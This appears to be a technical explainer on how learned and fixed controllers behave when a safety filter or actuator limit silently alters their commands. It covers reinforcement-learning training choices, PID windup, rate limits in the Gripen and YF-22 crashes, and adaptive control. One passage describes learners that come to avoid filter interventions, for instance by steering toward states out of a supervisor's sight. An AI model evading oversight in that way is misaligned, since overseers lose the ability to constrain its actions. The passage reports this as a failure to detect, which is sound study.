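# How Learned Policies Behave When an External Filter Silently Alters Their Actions

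## What a silent action filter is and what could go wrong

An action filter sits between a controller and the machine it steers, and can change a command before the machine carries it out. Engineers use such filters with controllers they cannot fully verify, especially neural networks trained by trial and error. The filter protects the machine, but it also means the machine may do something other than what the network commanded, and in many designs the network receives no signal when that happens.

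In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) flew a small drone, the Crazyflie 2.0 quadrotor, along a figure-eight path. Twenty-five times a second, a neural network received the drone's horizontal position, velocity, and roll and pitch angles, and output the roll and pitch the drone should take next. A safety filter limited these commands to between −0.25 and 0.25 radians, about 14 degrees either way, and also corrected commands that would later have carried the drone out of its permitted area. If the network output a roll of 0.40 radians, the drone would receive at most 0.25. At the next reading, the network would receive the drone's new position and actual tilt, but no information about the correction.

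The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, which here is the network. Its output is the proposed action, and what reaches the motors after the filter is the executed action. These are also commonly called the "desired" and "actual" input in aerospace engineering, and the "raw" or "latent" action and the "executed" action in machine learning.

### The learning loop

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. At each step the policy receives the state of the system, or an observation of it, and puts out an action. The system moves to a new state, and the learner receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The drone's reward was $r = \exp(-2d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance in meters between the drone and the point on the path where it should have been. That gives 1 for perfect tracking and about 0.61 at half a meter off. Training aims at a high return,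 which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

Many methods for continuous actions train a second network beside the policy. This is the critic, which estimates the return that will follow a state, or a state and an action together. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters $\theta$ so that the expected return goes up. For a policy that draws its actions at random from a distribution, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, give it as

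$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\Psi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability density that the policy gives to action $a$ in state $s$, and $\Psi$ measures how good the action was, often by how much its return exceeded the critic's estimate for that state. The update makes actions that did better than expected more likely and the others less likely. The formula takes only one $a$, but with a filter in place, this could be either the action the policy chose or the action the filter let through. Which one the algorithm uses considerably affects what the policy learns.

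Algorithms also differ in whose experience they learn from. An on-policy algorithm, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs data from the current policy. An off-policy algorithm, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), can also learn from stored data that other policies produced, including earlier versions of its own. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022), both algorithms store the observation, action and reward from each step. SAC also stores the next observation, while PPO also stores the critic's estimate and the log-probability that the policy gave to the action.

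That last entry makes it awkward to store the executed action instead of the proposed one, because the executed action did not come from the policy's distribution. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore argue that an on-policy algorithm must store the proposed action, while an off-policy algorithm may store either. Hamilton and colleagues still tried storing each action with both types of algorithm.

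### Clipping, projection and override

Write $a$ for the proposed action and $\bar a$ for the executed one. Clipping replaces an out-of-range value by the nearest value between a lower limit $\ell$ and an upper limit $h$:

$$\bar a = \max(\ell, \min(h, a)).$$

*When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) trains PPO on a simulated game between a broker and a trader, with limits of −100 and 100 in every state. A smooth alternative to clipping squeezes the whole number line into the permitted range. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) covers both clipping and the smooth form, which is $\bar a = (\tanh a + 1)/2$ for an action range from 0 to 1. Under the smooth form, two different proposals never give the same result, but every proposal above about 1.47 lands in the top 5% of the range and every proposal below about −1.47 lands in the bottom 5%.

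Action projection replaces an unsafe action by the closest action in a safe set $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$, which may change with the state:

$$\bar a = \underset{b \,\in\, A_{\text{safe}}(s)}{\arg\min}\ \|b - a\|^2.$$

This type of filter replaces any action outside the safe set with the closest action inside it, and passes all other actions through unchanged. If the set is convex, there is only one closest action. Clipping is the special case in which the safe set is a box with fixed sides. *CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter of this type on a simulated quadrotor. The filter makes the smallest change to the policy's torque command that keeps the predicted roll and pitch within 60 degrees and also damps the rotation.

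An override takes no account of how close the replacement is to the proposal. It substitutes an action $\psi(s)$ from another source:

$$\bar a = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s), \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Some filters replace the policy's action with a different one, which *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) calls action replacement. The substitute can be a random safe action, the output of a failsafe controller or a person's choice. Some overrides hand control back to the policy as soon as the danger is past. Others keep the backup controller in charge until the system meets a separate release condition, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) calls these latched.

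Suppose a policy commands 0.40 radians of roll and 0.10 of pitch. Clipping each angle at 0.25 gives (0.25, 0.10). If the limit instead applied to the combined tilt, the safe set would be a disk of radius 0.25, and projecting onto it would give roughly (0.24, 0.06), reducing the small pitch angle as well as the roll. An override to level flight would give (0, 0) regardless of the original command.

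### Three meanings of "silent"

A filter can be silent toward the policy, toward the learning algorithm, or in the reward, and a system may combine any of these.

A filter is silent toward the policy when its correction is missing from the policy's observations. The policy that Cesareo and colleagues train receives fifteen numbers, which cover the drone's velocity, its rotation, the direction of gravity, and the desired position and velocity, but not the torque correction. The policy could still detect part of the correction indirectly, because a torque that the filter has weakened makes the drone rotate more slowly at the next step. So a silent filter may well be detectable, but whether a network uses such traces has to be tested by experiment.

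A filter is silent toward the learning algorithm when the training record omits the executed action. This is common practice. In the popular library Stable-Baselines3, the environment receives the clipped action while the program saves the unclipped one for training (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm*). *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) reports the same handling in OpenAI's older Baselines code. Many people who train PPO on a task with bounded continuous actions are therefore training with a small silent filter, the clipping step.

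In the reward, silence means that the score depends only on what the system did. Proposals of 0.30 and 0.40 radians that both become 0.25 then earn exactly the same, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. The usual remedy is a correction penalty:

$$r' = r - \alpha \|a - \bar a\|^2.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, cutting 0.40 to 0.25 reduces the drone's reward by 0.0225, which is small compared with the 0.61 it receives half a meter from its target. With $\alpha = 10$, the reduction is 0.225, a strong incentive to stay inside the limits. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried $\alpha$ values of 0.1, 1, and 10 in the experiments on the real drone.

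"Silent" means only that the policy gets no report of the filter's changes. The other two columns of the table must be stated separately for each system.

| Set-up | Correction in the policy's observations? | Action in the training record | Correction in the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with default clipping | No | Proposed | No |
| Filter in training, no penalty | No | Proposed | No |
| Filter in training, with correction penalty | No | Proposed | Yes |
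| Filter in training, corrected action stored | No | Executed | No |
| Filter in training, both versions stored | No | Both, whenever the filter intervenes | Only in the entry for the proposed action |
| Filter added after training | No | None, as learning has ended | No |

Research groups differ widely in which action they record. Krasowski and colleagues compare seventeen general-purpose methods that replace or project actions. Five train on the proposed action with the plain reward, six on the proposed action with a penalty, and only two on the executed action. The other four use a special algorithm, apply the filter only in deployment, or have no entry for this point. A finding about "training with a safety filter" therefore usually concerns a learner that never records the executed action, and it may not apply to one that does.

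The table omits two kinds of design. Some researchers build the projection into the policy as its last layer and compute the gradient through it, so the correction becomes part of the policy's own calculation. Other filters notify the operator when they intervene. For example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter overrides the pilot when a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues list among its requirements that it notify the pilot when the maneuver starts and ends.

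### Three suspected failures

One risk is that errors compound. A small gap between the proposed and executed actions could push the system into states that were rare in training, where the policy proposes worse actions and the gap widens. It would suggest compounding if corrections and tracking errors grew during a single run, and grew faster than they do when the same policy runs without the filter or receives the executed action as an extra input. Errors that stay level, or that shrink once the filter stops intervening, would be evidence against compounding.

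There is some reason to expect the milder outcome for a policy like the drone's, because it computes each command from the current state alone and the network retains nothing from a blocked command. Policies with memory are at greater risk, since a growing internal state causes windup in classical controllers whose actuators have reached their limits. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* compares plain feedforward networks with LSTMs, which carry an internal state from one step to the next.

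A policy might also learn to push against the limit. During training, its average proposed action would move further and further past the limit while the executed actions and the return stayed the same. In operation, it would propose forbidden actions step after step. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe a version of this behavior in operation called chattering, in which the controller keeps commanding moves across a constraint, the filter keeps blocking them, and the motion turns jerky.

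But a high rate of intervention is weak evidence for the claim by itself. If the best permitted action is at the limit, as it may be for a drone in a hard turn, a policy whose average proposal is also at the limit will exceed it about half the time through random exploration alone. It is more informative to measure how far beyond the limit the proposals lie and whether that distance grows. Proposals that settle near the limit or return inside it would be evidence against the claim.

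Pushing also differs from evasion, which produces few interventions. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) distinguishes learners that ignore changes to their actions from learners that come to avoid them. A learner can avoid changes by steering toward states where the filter constrains it less, such as those out of a supervisor's sight, or by choosing actions that do not trigger the filter. A policy that has become safe will also show few interventions, so telling it apart from an evasive one requires looking at the states each policy visits.

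The remaining concern is that the learner may attribute a result to an action that never took place. If the drone's training record stores proposed actions, it pairs a proposed tilt of 0.40 radians with the motion produced by a tilt of 0.25. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the policy will be used with the filter. Markgraf and colleagues describe a standard view in which the filter counts as part of the environment. In that environment, proposing 0.40 does produce the motion of 0.25, so a critic that has learned the pairing is correct. The same critic is wrong about a drone without the filter, which would tilt by the full 0.40 radians (23 degrees).

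A fair test compares the critic's estimates with the actual returns, with the filter on and with it off. The claim would be fully supported if, with the filter on, the critic makes greater errors than a comparable critic trained without a filter. If the extra errors appear only with the filter off, the problem is limited to removing the filter. Finding no extra errors in either case would count against the claim.

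The full version looks most plausible where the filter's response depends on something the policy cannot observe. With a latched override, for example, the same proposal in the same state leads to different executed actions depending on whether the backup controller is still in charge. Unless the observations include that fact, the results differ for no reason the learner can observe.

### When the filter is present

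Which of these failures can occur depends on when the filter is active. Langlois and Everitt give the example of a supervisor who keeps a self-driving car from leaving the road during training but is absent afterward. The policy may then show filter dependence, meaning that it behaves badly without the filter. Hamilton and colleagues test for this by evaluating each trained policy with and without the filter.

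If a filter is added only at deployment and the policy's parameters stay fixed, the filter cannot distort learning, so the policy's proposals don't drift and no critic learns the wrong pairing. Compounding error and chattering are still possible because the filtered system responds differently from the one the policy trained on. The baseline policies of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues are filtered only at deployment.

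When the filter is active during both training and evaluation, the policy trains on the system it will later control, so the filter is best viewed as part of the environment. The training and evaluation filters may still differ in detail. In the drone study, the filter minimized its change to only the current command during training, but to the current and next commands together during evaluation, which reduced chattering.

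## Windup and anti-windup in fixed controllers

Every valve, motor and throttle has a limit, and in the simplest designs that limit acts as a silent action filter, probably the oldest kind. The controllers in this section follow fixed rules, so no learning algorithm can record the wrong action. But if the controller does not receive the executed action, windup can still occur, a failure simple enough to calculate by hand.

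### Why the integral keeps growing

Most industrial controllers are of the proportional-integral (PI) type or add a derivative term (PID). Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, where 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID. A PI controller compares a target $r$ with the measured state $x$ and computes its command from the error $e = r - x$:

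$$v = k_p e + I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = k_i e.$$

Here $v$ is the command, or proposed action, and $u$ is the input that the actuator delivers, or executed action. The proportional term $k_p e$ reacts to the present error. The integral $I$ adds up past errors and is the controller's only memory.

Proportional control alone stops short of the target because its command is zero when the error is zero. In one of Åström and Murray's examples, the state settles 50% short of the target with a gain of 1 and 17% short with a gain of 5. Adding an integral term removes this shortfall. The integral stops changing only when the error is zero, so if the system settles, it settles at the target.

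The same property causes trouble when the actuator reaches its limit. A larger command then has no further effect on the error, but the integral keeps accumulating that error. When the error changes sign, the accumulated sum holds the command above the limit until enough error of the opposite sign has reduced the sum.

Åström and Murray simulate a car on cruise control that meets a 6-degree slope five seconds into the run. The throttle opens fully, but the car slows down and regains speed only gradually. It is back at its set speed at 25 seconds, but by then the integral has grown so large that the throttle stays fully open. The car overshoots and does not settle until about 40 seconds.

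### A worked example

Consider a system with the equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + u, \qquad |u| \le 1.$$

Under a constant input $u$, the system settles at $x = u$, so from rest it can never exceed 1. Both gains are 1, and the system starts at rest with the integral at zero. The target is 2, which is out of reach, for the first ten seconds and 0.5 after that.

The command starts at 2 and the actuator delivers 1. The state rises as $x = 1 - e^{-t}$, which leaves an error of $1 + e^{-t}$. Adding this up gives

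$$I(t) = t + 1 - e^{-t}, \qquad v(t) = t + 2.$$

After ten seconds the integral is about 11 and the command is 12, though the actuator has delivered 1 the whole time.

Now the target drops to 0.5. The state is at 1, so the error is −0.5 and the command falls only to 10.5. The actuator still delivers its maximum of 1, so the state stays at twice the target while the integral shrinks by half a unit per second. The command gets back to the limit when $10.5 - 0.5\tau = 1$, which is after 19 seconds. Normal control then needs about four more seconds to bring the state within 0.05 of the target.

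Each extra second spent on the unreachable target would add two seconds to the delay, because the error was 1 while the integral grew and is only half that while it shrinks. With an unlimited actuator, the same controller would have followed both targets smoothly.

### The main remedies

Conditional integration stops the integral while the actuator is at its limit. At each time step the controller computes the command, clips it to the permitted range, and updates the integral only if clipping changed nothing. In the worked example the command exceeds the limit from the start, so the integral stays at zero for all ten seconds. When the target drops, the command goes straight to −0.5. This is an overreaction, because holding the state at 0.5 takes an input of 0.5. The state dips to about 0.28 before it recovers. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning*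 (Lakhani, Chowdhury and Lu, 2021) uses this method in a loop where a learning algorithm adjusts the gains.

Back-calculation lets the integral keep running but feeds the difference between delivered and commanded input back into it:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k_i e + \frac{u - v}{T_t}.$$

The added term is zero as long as the actuator delivers what the controller commands. At the upper limit $u - v$ is negative and pulls the integral down, faster if the tracking time constant $T_t$ is short. With $T_t = 1$ in the worked example, substituting $v = e + I$ gives

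$$\frac{dI}{dt} = e + u - (e + I) = u - I.$$

The error term has cancelled, so the integral now follows the delivered input and settles at 1, while the command stays at 2. When the target falls, the command becomes $-0.5 + 1 = 0.5$, which is inside the limits and is exactly the input the new target requires.

The recovery is this clean partly because the gains, chosen as round numbers, happen to cancel the system's own dynamics. But for any PI controller, the error drops out of the integral's equation if $T_t$ equals the integral time $T_i = k_p/k_i$, a common rule of thumb. The integral then obeys $dI/dt = (u - I)/T_i$, so it is a running average of the inputs the actuator actually delivered.

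A longer $T_t$ brings back some of the windup. In the example, the integral settles at $T_t$, so with $T_t = 3$ it climbs toward 3 and the command stays at the limit for about two seconds after the target drops. A very short $T_t$ gives nearly the same dip as conditional integration. Åström and Murray add that if the correction is too strong, measurement noise can wrongly reset the integral.

| Controller in the worked example | Integral after 10 s | Command just after the target drops | Further time at the limit | Time until the state stays within 0.05 of the target |
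|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11 | 10.5 | 19 s | 23 s |
| Conditional integration | 0 | −0.5 | none | 4.3 s |
| Back-calculation, $T_t = 1$ | 1 | 0.5 | none | 2.3 s |
| Back-calculation, $T_t = 3$ | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2 s | 5.9 s |

The ranking in the table does not hold in general. *Anti-Windup in PID Control* (Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues, 2026) simulated eight schemes on first-order systems with a delay and found that none was best in every case. For unreachable targets, back-calculation with $T_t = T_i$ usually did best, and in heavily saturated cases a poor scheme could accumulate up to fifteen times as much error as the best one. For a temporary disturbance, the optimal $T_t$ was always shorter than $T_i$.

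Many controllers remember more than a single integral. They run a state estimator, also called an observer, which is a model of the system that predicts the state from the input and corrects the prediction with each measurement. For the system above, an estimator with correction gain $L$ is

$$\frac{d\hat x}{dt} = -\hat x + w + L(x - \hat x),$$

where $w$ is the input supplied to the model. Subtracting the real system's equation shows how the estimation error $\varepsilon = \hat x - x$ develops:

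$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} = -(1 + L)\,\varepsilon + (w - u).$$

If $w$ is the delivered input, the last term vanishes and the estimation error decays to zero, even at the limit. If $w$ is the command, the error settles at $(v - u)/(1 + L)$. With $L = 1$, a command of 2 and a delivered input of 1, the estimate settles at 1.5 while the true state is 1. The model and the sensor are both correct, so the whole error comes from feeding the estimator the wrong input.

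Åström and Murray's remedy is to pass the command through a model of the actuator's limit and give the result to the estimator. This requires no extra sensor if the model is accurate. In back-calculation, the controller can likewise clip its own command to predict what the actuator will deliver. A fixed, known limit is therefore easy to correct for. If the filter's response depends on something the controller cannot observe, the controller has to receive the executed action from outside.

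### Why memory matters

These methods began as separate tricks. *Integrator Windup and How to Avoid It* (Åström and Rundqwist, 1989) unified them in a general procedure, and *Integrators, Nonlinearities and Antireset Windup for Different Control Structures* (Wittenmark, 1989) treated PID, cascaded and state-feedback controllers together. In a related line of work, which Caparroz and colleagues trace to Hanus and colleagues (1987), the correction acts on all of a controller's internal states. Correcting the integral alone may not be enough, because a filtered derivative or a feedforward path can also stop matching the actuator's output. Zaccarian and Teel, and Tarbouriech and Turner, later worked on modern anti-windup design.

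A controller with memory must update that memory from what the actuator did. Back-calculation and the corrected estimator do this using the delivered input itself, while conditional integration uses only whether the delivered input differs from the command.

The principle also applies to overrides. Many industrial controllers can be switched to manual operation, during which the automatic controller's integral could drift. Åström and Murray feed the difference between the manual input and the controller's command back to the integral, so that the command tracks the manual input. This prevents a jolt when the operator switches back to automatic.

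A controller without memory cannot wind up in this sense. Its command depends only on the present reading, $v = \pi(x)$ for a given target, so nothing builds up while the actuator is at its limit. With the proportional term alone, the command in the worked example would be $2 - x$, or about 1 after ten seconds. When the target dropped, the command would immediately become −0.5, no matter how long the actuator had been at its limit. But a steady error would remain without the integral term, and the state would settle at 0.25 instead of 0.5.

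A feedforward network with fixed parameters, like the drone policy in the previous section, belongs in this category. However, its designers can reintroduce memory through the observations. If one input is a running sum of past tracking errors, that sum will wind up just as an integral does. A recurrent network has its own memory, but that memory need not behave like an integral, so whether it winds up has to be tested experimentally. Parameters that change during operation or training are another kind of memory, and they raise separate problems for adaptive controllers and for policy training.

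### What anti-windup cannot repair

Anti-windup changes the command, but it cannot make the actuator any stronger. No scheme brings the state in the worked example to 2. Since that system is stable, the only cost is a missed target, but an unstable system can be lost altogether. Changing one sign gives the simplest case:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x + u, \qquad |u| \le 1.$$

Without input, this system moves away from zero and speeds up as it goes. If $x$ is greater than 1, the state keeps growing whatever the controller does, because even the strongest opposing input, $u = -1$, leaves $dx/dt = x - 1 > 0$. Starting from 1.1 with full opposing input, the state follows $x = 1 + 0.1e^t$ and passes 3 after about three seconds.

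From a starting point $x_0$ between 0 and 1, the same input gives

$$x(t) = 1 - (1 - x_0)\,e^t,$$

which reaches zero after $\ln\frac{1}{1 - x_0}$ seconds. That is 2.3 seconds from 0.9 and 4.6 seconds from 0.99. At exactly 1 the controller can hold the state but not bring it back. By symmetry, the recoverable region is the interval between −1 and 1. Its size depends on the system and the limit, so a better controller cannot enlarge it.

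A poor controller can still drive the state out of the recoverable region. The simple rule $v = -2x$ has no memory and recovers from everywhere inside the region. But suppose the state is at 0.5 and a wound-up integral is still holding the actuator at $+1$. The state then follows $x = -1 + 1.5e^t$ and leaves the region after 0.29 seconds. The stable system went through 19 seconds of the same fault and merely responded late. Anti-windup is therefore far more urgent for an unstable system, but it cannot help once the state has left the region.

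### Limits on speed

Actuators also have a maximum speed. An aircraft's elevator, for example, can turn only so many degrees per second. If a command changes faster than that, the elevator falls behind, even when the commanded angle is within its range.

Suppose the command swings back and forth as $A\sin\omega t$ and the surface's top speed is $V$. The command's own top speed is $A\omega$, so the surface can keep up as long as $A \le V/\omega$. With a much larger command it moves at full speed all the time and traces a triangular wave of amplitude $\pi V/(2\omega)$. It turns around only when the command crosses its position, which happens after the command has passed its peak. The resulting lag, as a fraction of the cycle expressed in angle, is

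$$\varphi = \arccos\frac{\pi V}{2\omega A},$$

and the delay in seconds is $\varphi/\omega$.

If the surface can move at most 60 degrees per second and the command oscillates at 0.67 cycles per second, the surface follows a command of 14 degrees either way without extra lag. When the command is 30 degrees either way, the surface moves only about 22 degrees and lags by 0.17 seconds. At 45 degrees, it still moves about 22 degrees, but the lag grows to 0.25 seconds. Beyond a certain point, a larger command adds delay without adding movement.

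A lag of 0.17 seconds is about 42 degrees of this cycle. A control loop's phase margin is the extra lag it can take before oscillations grow, and Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), of the aircraft maker Saab, give 45 degrees as typical for a modern unstable fighter. A surface at its speed limit could use up nearly all of this margin.

A speed limit also creates a recoverable region of its own. In the unstable system $dx/dt = x + u$, let $u$ now have no fixed bounds but move by at most $R$ per second, and define $z = x + u$. Then

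$$\frac{dz}{dt} = z + \frac{du}{dt}, \qquad \left|\frac{du}{dt}\right| \le R,$$

which is the earlier equation with $R$ in place of 1. Recovery is possible only while $|x + u| < R$. If $R = 1$ and the surface is centered, a controller can bring the state back from 0.9. If earlier commands have left the surface at $+0.5$, it can no longer do so from anything above 0.5. The surface's position thus acts as a memory of past commands, even if the controller has none.

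### How a skilled pilot makes it worse

A pilot who does not know that the control surface lags behind the stick will respond to the wrong situation. Suppose the nose is too high and the pilot pushes the stick forward. The surface is still moving the other way from the previous command, so the nose keeps rising and the pilot pushes harder. By the time the surface reaches the commanded position, the nose may already be coming down, and the oversized correction drives it too low. The pilot then pulls back, also too hard and too late. Larger stick movements lengthen the delay, which makes the next error larger and produces what engineers call a pilot-induced oscillation.

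Skill offers little protection, because an experienced pilot makes quick, firm corrections that suit an aircraft that responds promptly. According to *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (National Academies Press), a pilot in a demanding tracking task typically leaves a gain margin of about 1.5. If the pilot or the aircraft then reacts 50% more strongly, the combined system reaches the edge of instability.

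In some older aircraft, the stick took more force to move when the actuator reached its top speed. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, where electrical signals replace the mechanical linkage, the pilot's only cue may be that the aircraft behaves oddly. The actuator's speed limit then acts as a silent filter between the pilot and the control surface.

The onset can be sudden. The National Academies Press volume describes a test of an F-14 fighter with a backup control system that cut the top speed of its tail surfaces from 35 to 10 degrees per second. The aircraft handled well until it was about five feet from a tanker's refueling basket. When its probe touched the basket, a violent oscillation began. On a later flight with a similar oscillation, instruments recorded that the pilot's stick movements had tripled in the seconds before contact.

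### The Gripen and YF-22 accidents

The JAS 39 Gripen is a Swedish fighter that is unstable without its computers. On August 8, 1993, one crashed during a flying display over central Stockholm. The official Swedish account is Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993). The pilot had flown 4,364 military hours and about fifty Gripen displays.

The pilot was rolling out of a slow, steep turn when the aircraft rolled faster than he expected and went about 20 degrees past level. His correction drove the control surfaces to their maximum speed, and the delay between his stick input and the aircraft's response grew. An oscillation built up in both roll and pitch. He then pulled back hard while the automatic stabilization was also raising the nose. The nose shot up, and the stabilization soon needed more surface deflection than was mechanically possible. Pushing the stick fully forward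 no longer helped. About 2.5 seconds after the end of the turn, the aircraft was uncontrollable, and he ejected.

The National Academies Press volume reports that the effective delay between the pitch stick and the aircraft's response rose from under 100 milliseconds to around 800. The unstable system $dx/dt = x + u$ with $|u| \le 1$ roughly illustrates the effect of such a delay. If nothing opposes the drift for $\tau$ seconds, the state grows by a factor of $e^\tau$. The input can only bring the state back if its magnitude is still below 1, so it must start below $e^{-\tau}$. That threshold is 0.90 for a delay of 0.1 seconds and 0.45 for 0.8 seconds. The Gripen is far more complicated, but it too reached a state from which it could not recover with the surface movement available, at least at that height.

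Statens haverikommission found that the pilot had no information that the control system was saturated. The stick gave no feedback about the control surfaces' limits. There was a warning light for surface speed, but the designers had delayed all such warnings by about a second to avoid false alarms. The light came on too late to help, roughly when the pilot pushed the stick fully forward.

In Saab's own simulator studies of landings, pilots had to work extremely hard to keep control when the wing surfaces were rate limited, meaning they were moving at their maximum speed, for more than about 2% of the task. A test engineer had also made the simulated aircraft depart from controlled flight with a few full stick movements. The reviewers closed the report on this without action because they judged that a pilot would not fly that way.

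There is less evidence on the earlier Gripen crash. The first prototype crashed in February 1989, with the same pilot on board, and Statens haverikommission attributes both accidents to faults in the control system. Aviation Safety Network (2010), relying on unofficial sources, describes a pilot-induced oscillation during landing at Linköping. FlightGlobal also attributed both crashes to such oscillations and reported that Saab's new software limited the stick command as the control surfaces neared their top speed. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson proposed another remedy, compensating for the lag that a rate limiter adds.

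The American accident happened on April 25, 1992, when a YF-22 test aircraft was making a low pass over Edwards Air Force Base with its thrust-vectoring nozzles active, against the test procedures. When the pilot raised the landing gear, the control system switched to a much stronger response to the stick. This change, rather than the limit, started the oscillations. The aircraft pitched up and down about 40 feet above the runway and hit it after four or five oscillations. The pilot survived.

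The YF-22's tail surfaces could move at up to 60 degrees per second, and the oscillation ran at about 0.67 cycles per second. For these values, the formula above gives a triangular wave of about 22 degrees either way. The flight data show a roughly triangular wave of about 20 degrees, so the tail was moving at its speed limit almost the whole time. The pilot at first thought that something on the aircraft had failed, but investigators found no malfunction.

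### From pilots to trained networks

The mechanical part of these accidents should carry over to trained networks. The lag depends on the surface's top speed and on the size and frequency of the commands, so a network that issues the same commands will get the same lag. This is true even of a network without memory, because the lag is in the surface. A network trained on a fast actuator and then connected to a slower one would face much the same problem as the Gripen's pilot, especially if it does not observe the surface's position.

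The human part carries over less well. Stress and surprise can make a pilot's corrections sharper within seconds, whereas a network with fixed parameters applies the same rule throughout, and its commands grow only if that rule produces larger commands from its observations. But the network can't let go of the stick, the pilot's usual way out, unless someone has built in an equivalent. If the speed limit was present in training, the network may have learned gentler commands that avoid the problem, though we can't learn from flight accidents whether it would.

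Accidents are also a selected sample, so they can't show how often failures occur. Earlier in 1993, test pilots of the Swedish defense procurement agency had evaluated the Gripen on 18 flights. The warning for control-surface speed came on during hard maneuvers, including rolls at low speed like the one that began the August crash, but the pilots noticed no loss of handling. They recommended lowering the warning level or removing the warning.

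## Controllers that learn while their actuators are saturated

An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains while it runs. Engineers use such controllers on machines whose behavior they know only roughly. The theory of adaptive control is the oldest theory of learners whose actions are clipped. An actuator limit can corrupt the gains even if the controller has no integral term.

### How a limit corrupts the gains

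Consider a system with one state, where the engineer does not know $a$ or $b$ but does know that $b$ is positive:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax + bu, \qquad |u| \le u_{\max}.$$

In model reference adaptive control, the engineer specifies a reference model, a small simulation of how the system ought to respond to the target $r$. The controller computes its command $v$ from the state and the target:

$$\frac{dx_m}{dt} = a_m x_m + b_m r \quad (a_m < 0), \qquad v = k_x x + k_r r.$$

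With the gains $k_x^* = (a_m - a)/b$ and $k_r^* = b_m/b$, the system would behave exactly like the reference model. The controller cannot compute these values, so it searches for them using the tracking error $e = x - x_m$:

$$\frac{dk_x}{dt} = -\gamma e x, \qquad \frac{dk_r}{dt} = -\gamma e r.$$

If the target is positive and the state lags behind the model, $e$ is negative and $k_r$ rises, which strengthens the command. The constant $\gamma$ sets the speed of learning.

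Without a limit, this works from any starting gains. Let $\tilde k_x$ and $\tilde k_r$ be the distances of the gains from their ideal values, and define

$$V = \tfrac12 e^2 + \tfrac{b}{2\gamma}\left(\tilde k_x^2 + \tilde k_r^2\right).$$

Differentiating gives $dV/dt = a_m e^2$, which is never positive. The gains therefore stay bounded, and the tracking error dies out. With a limit, the system receives $u$ instead of $v$, and the same calculation gives

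$$\frac{dV}{dt} = a_m e^2 + b\,e\,(u - v).$$

When the state lags because the actuator is at its upper limit, $e$ and $u - v$ are both negative, so the added term is positive and $V$ can grow.

The stable system from the previous section, $dx/dt = -x + u$ with $|u| \le 1$, makes a clear example. Let the reference model be $dx_m/dt = -x_m + r$, so that the ideal gains are $k_x = 0$ and $k_r = 1$. The controller starts with exactly these gains and has nothing to learn. With $\gamma = 1$ and a target of 2, the model climbs to 2 but the system only to 1, and the error settles at −1. After the first few seconds the gains follow

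$$k_x \approx t - 1.5, \qquad k_r \approx 2t - 1.$$

After ten seconds the gains are 8.5 and 19, and the command is 46.5. If the target now drops to 0.5, the command falls only to 18, and the actuator stays at its limit for another 30 seconds, compared with 19 seconds for the PI controller with the same targets. When the command is back within the limit, the gains are about −5 and 12, still far from 0 and 1.

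Here the learning rule credits a result to the wrong action. It uses only the error, the state and the target, so it treats every command as if the actuator had delivered it in full.

### Correcting the error signal

One remedy is to estimate how much of the error comes from the limit and to learn only from the rest. Kárason and Annaswamy (1994), in *Adaptive control in the presence of input constraints*, developed this into a method with a stability proof. The derivation for the one-state system is in Kárason (1993), *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Input Constraints*, a master's thesis, which credits the basic idea to a 1975 proposal by Monopoli that had no such proof. The controller runs a side calculation,

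$$\frac{de_\Delta}{dt} = a_m e_\Delta + k_\Delta (u - v), \qquad e_u = e - e_\Delta,$$

and uses the augmented error $e_u$ in place of $e$ to adjust its gains. Since $k_\Delta$ should equal the unknown $b$, the controller learns it too, from $dk_\Delta/dt = \gamma e_u (u - v)$. With $e_u$ in place of $e$ and a term for the error in $k_\Delta$, the rate of change of $V$ is again $a_m e_u^2$, so saturation can no longer make the gains grow without bound.

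In the worked example with $k_\Delta = 1$, $e_\Delta$ always equals the tracking error, so the augmented error is zero and the gains stay at 0 and 1. When the target drops, the command goes straight to 0.5, the same clean recovery that back-calculation gave the PI controller.

But the state still missed its target by 1 for those ten seconds. The main difficulty in the proofs, according to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), is that a bounded augmented error does not imply a bounded tracking error, because $e$ and $e_\Delta$ can grow together. A proof must therefore bound the state separately.

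The method needs the delivered input $u$. If no sensor measures it, Kárason recommends clipping the command inside the controller at a level the actuator can certainly deliver.

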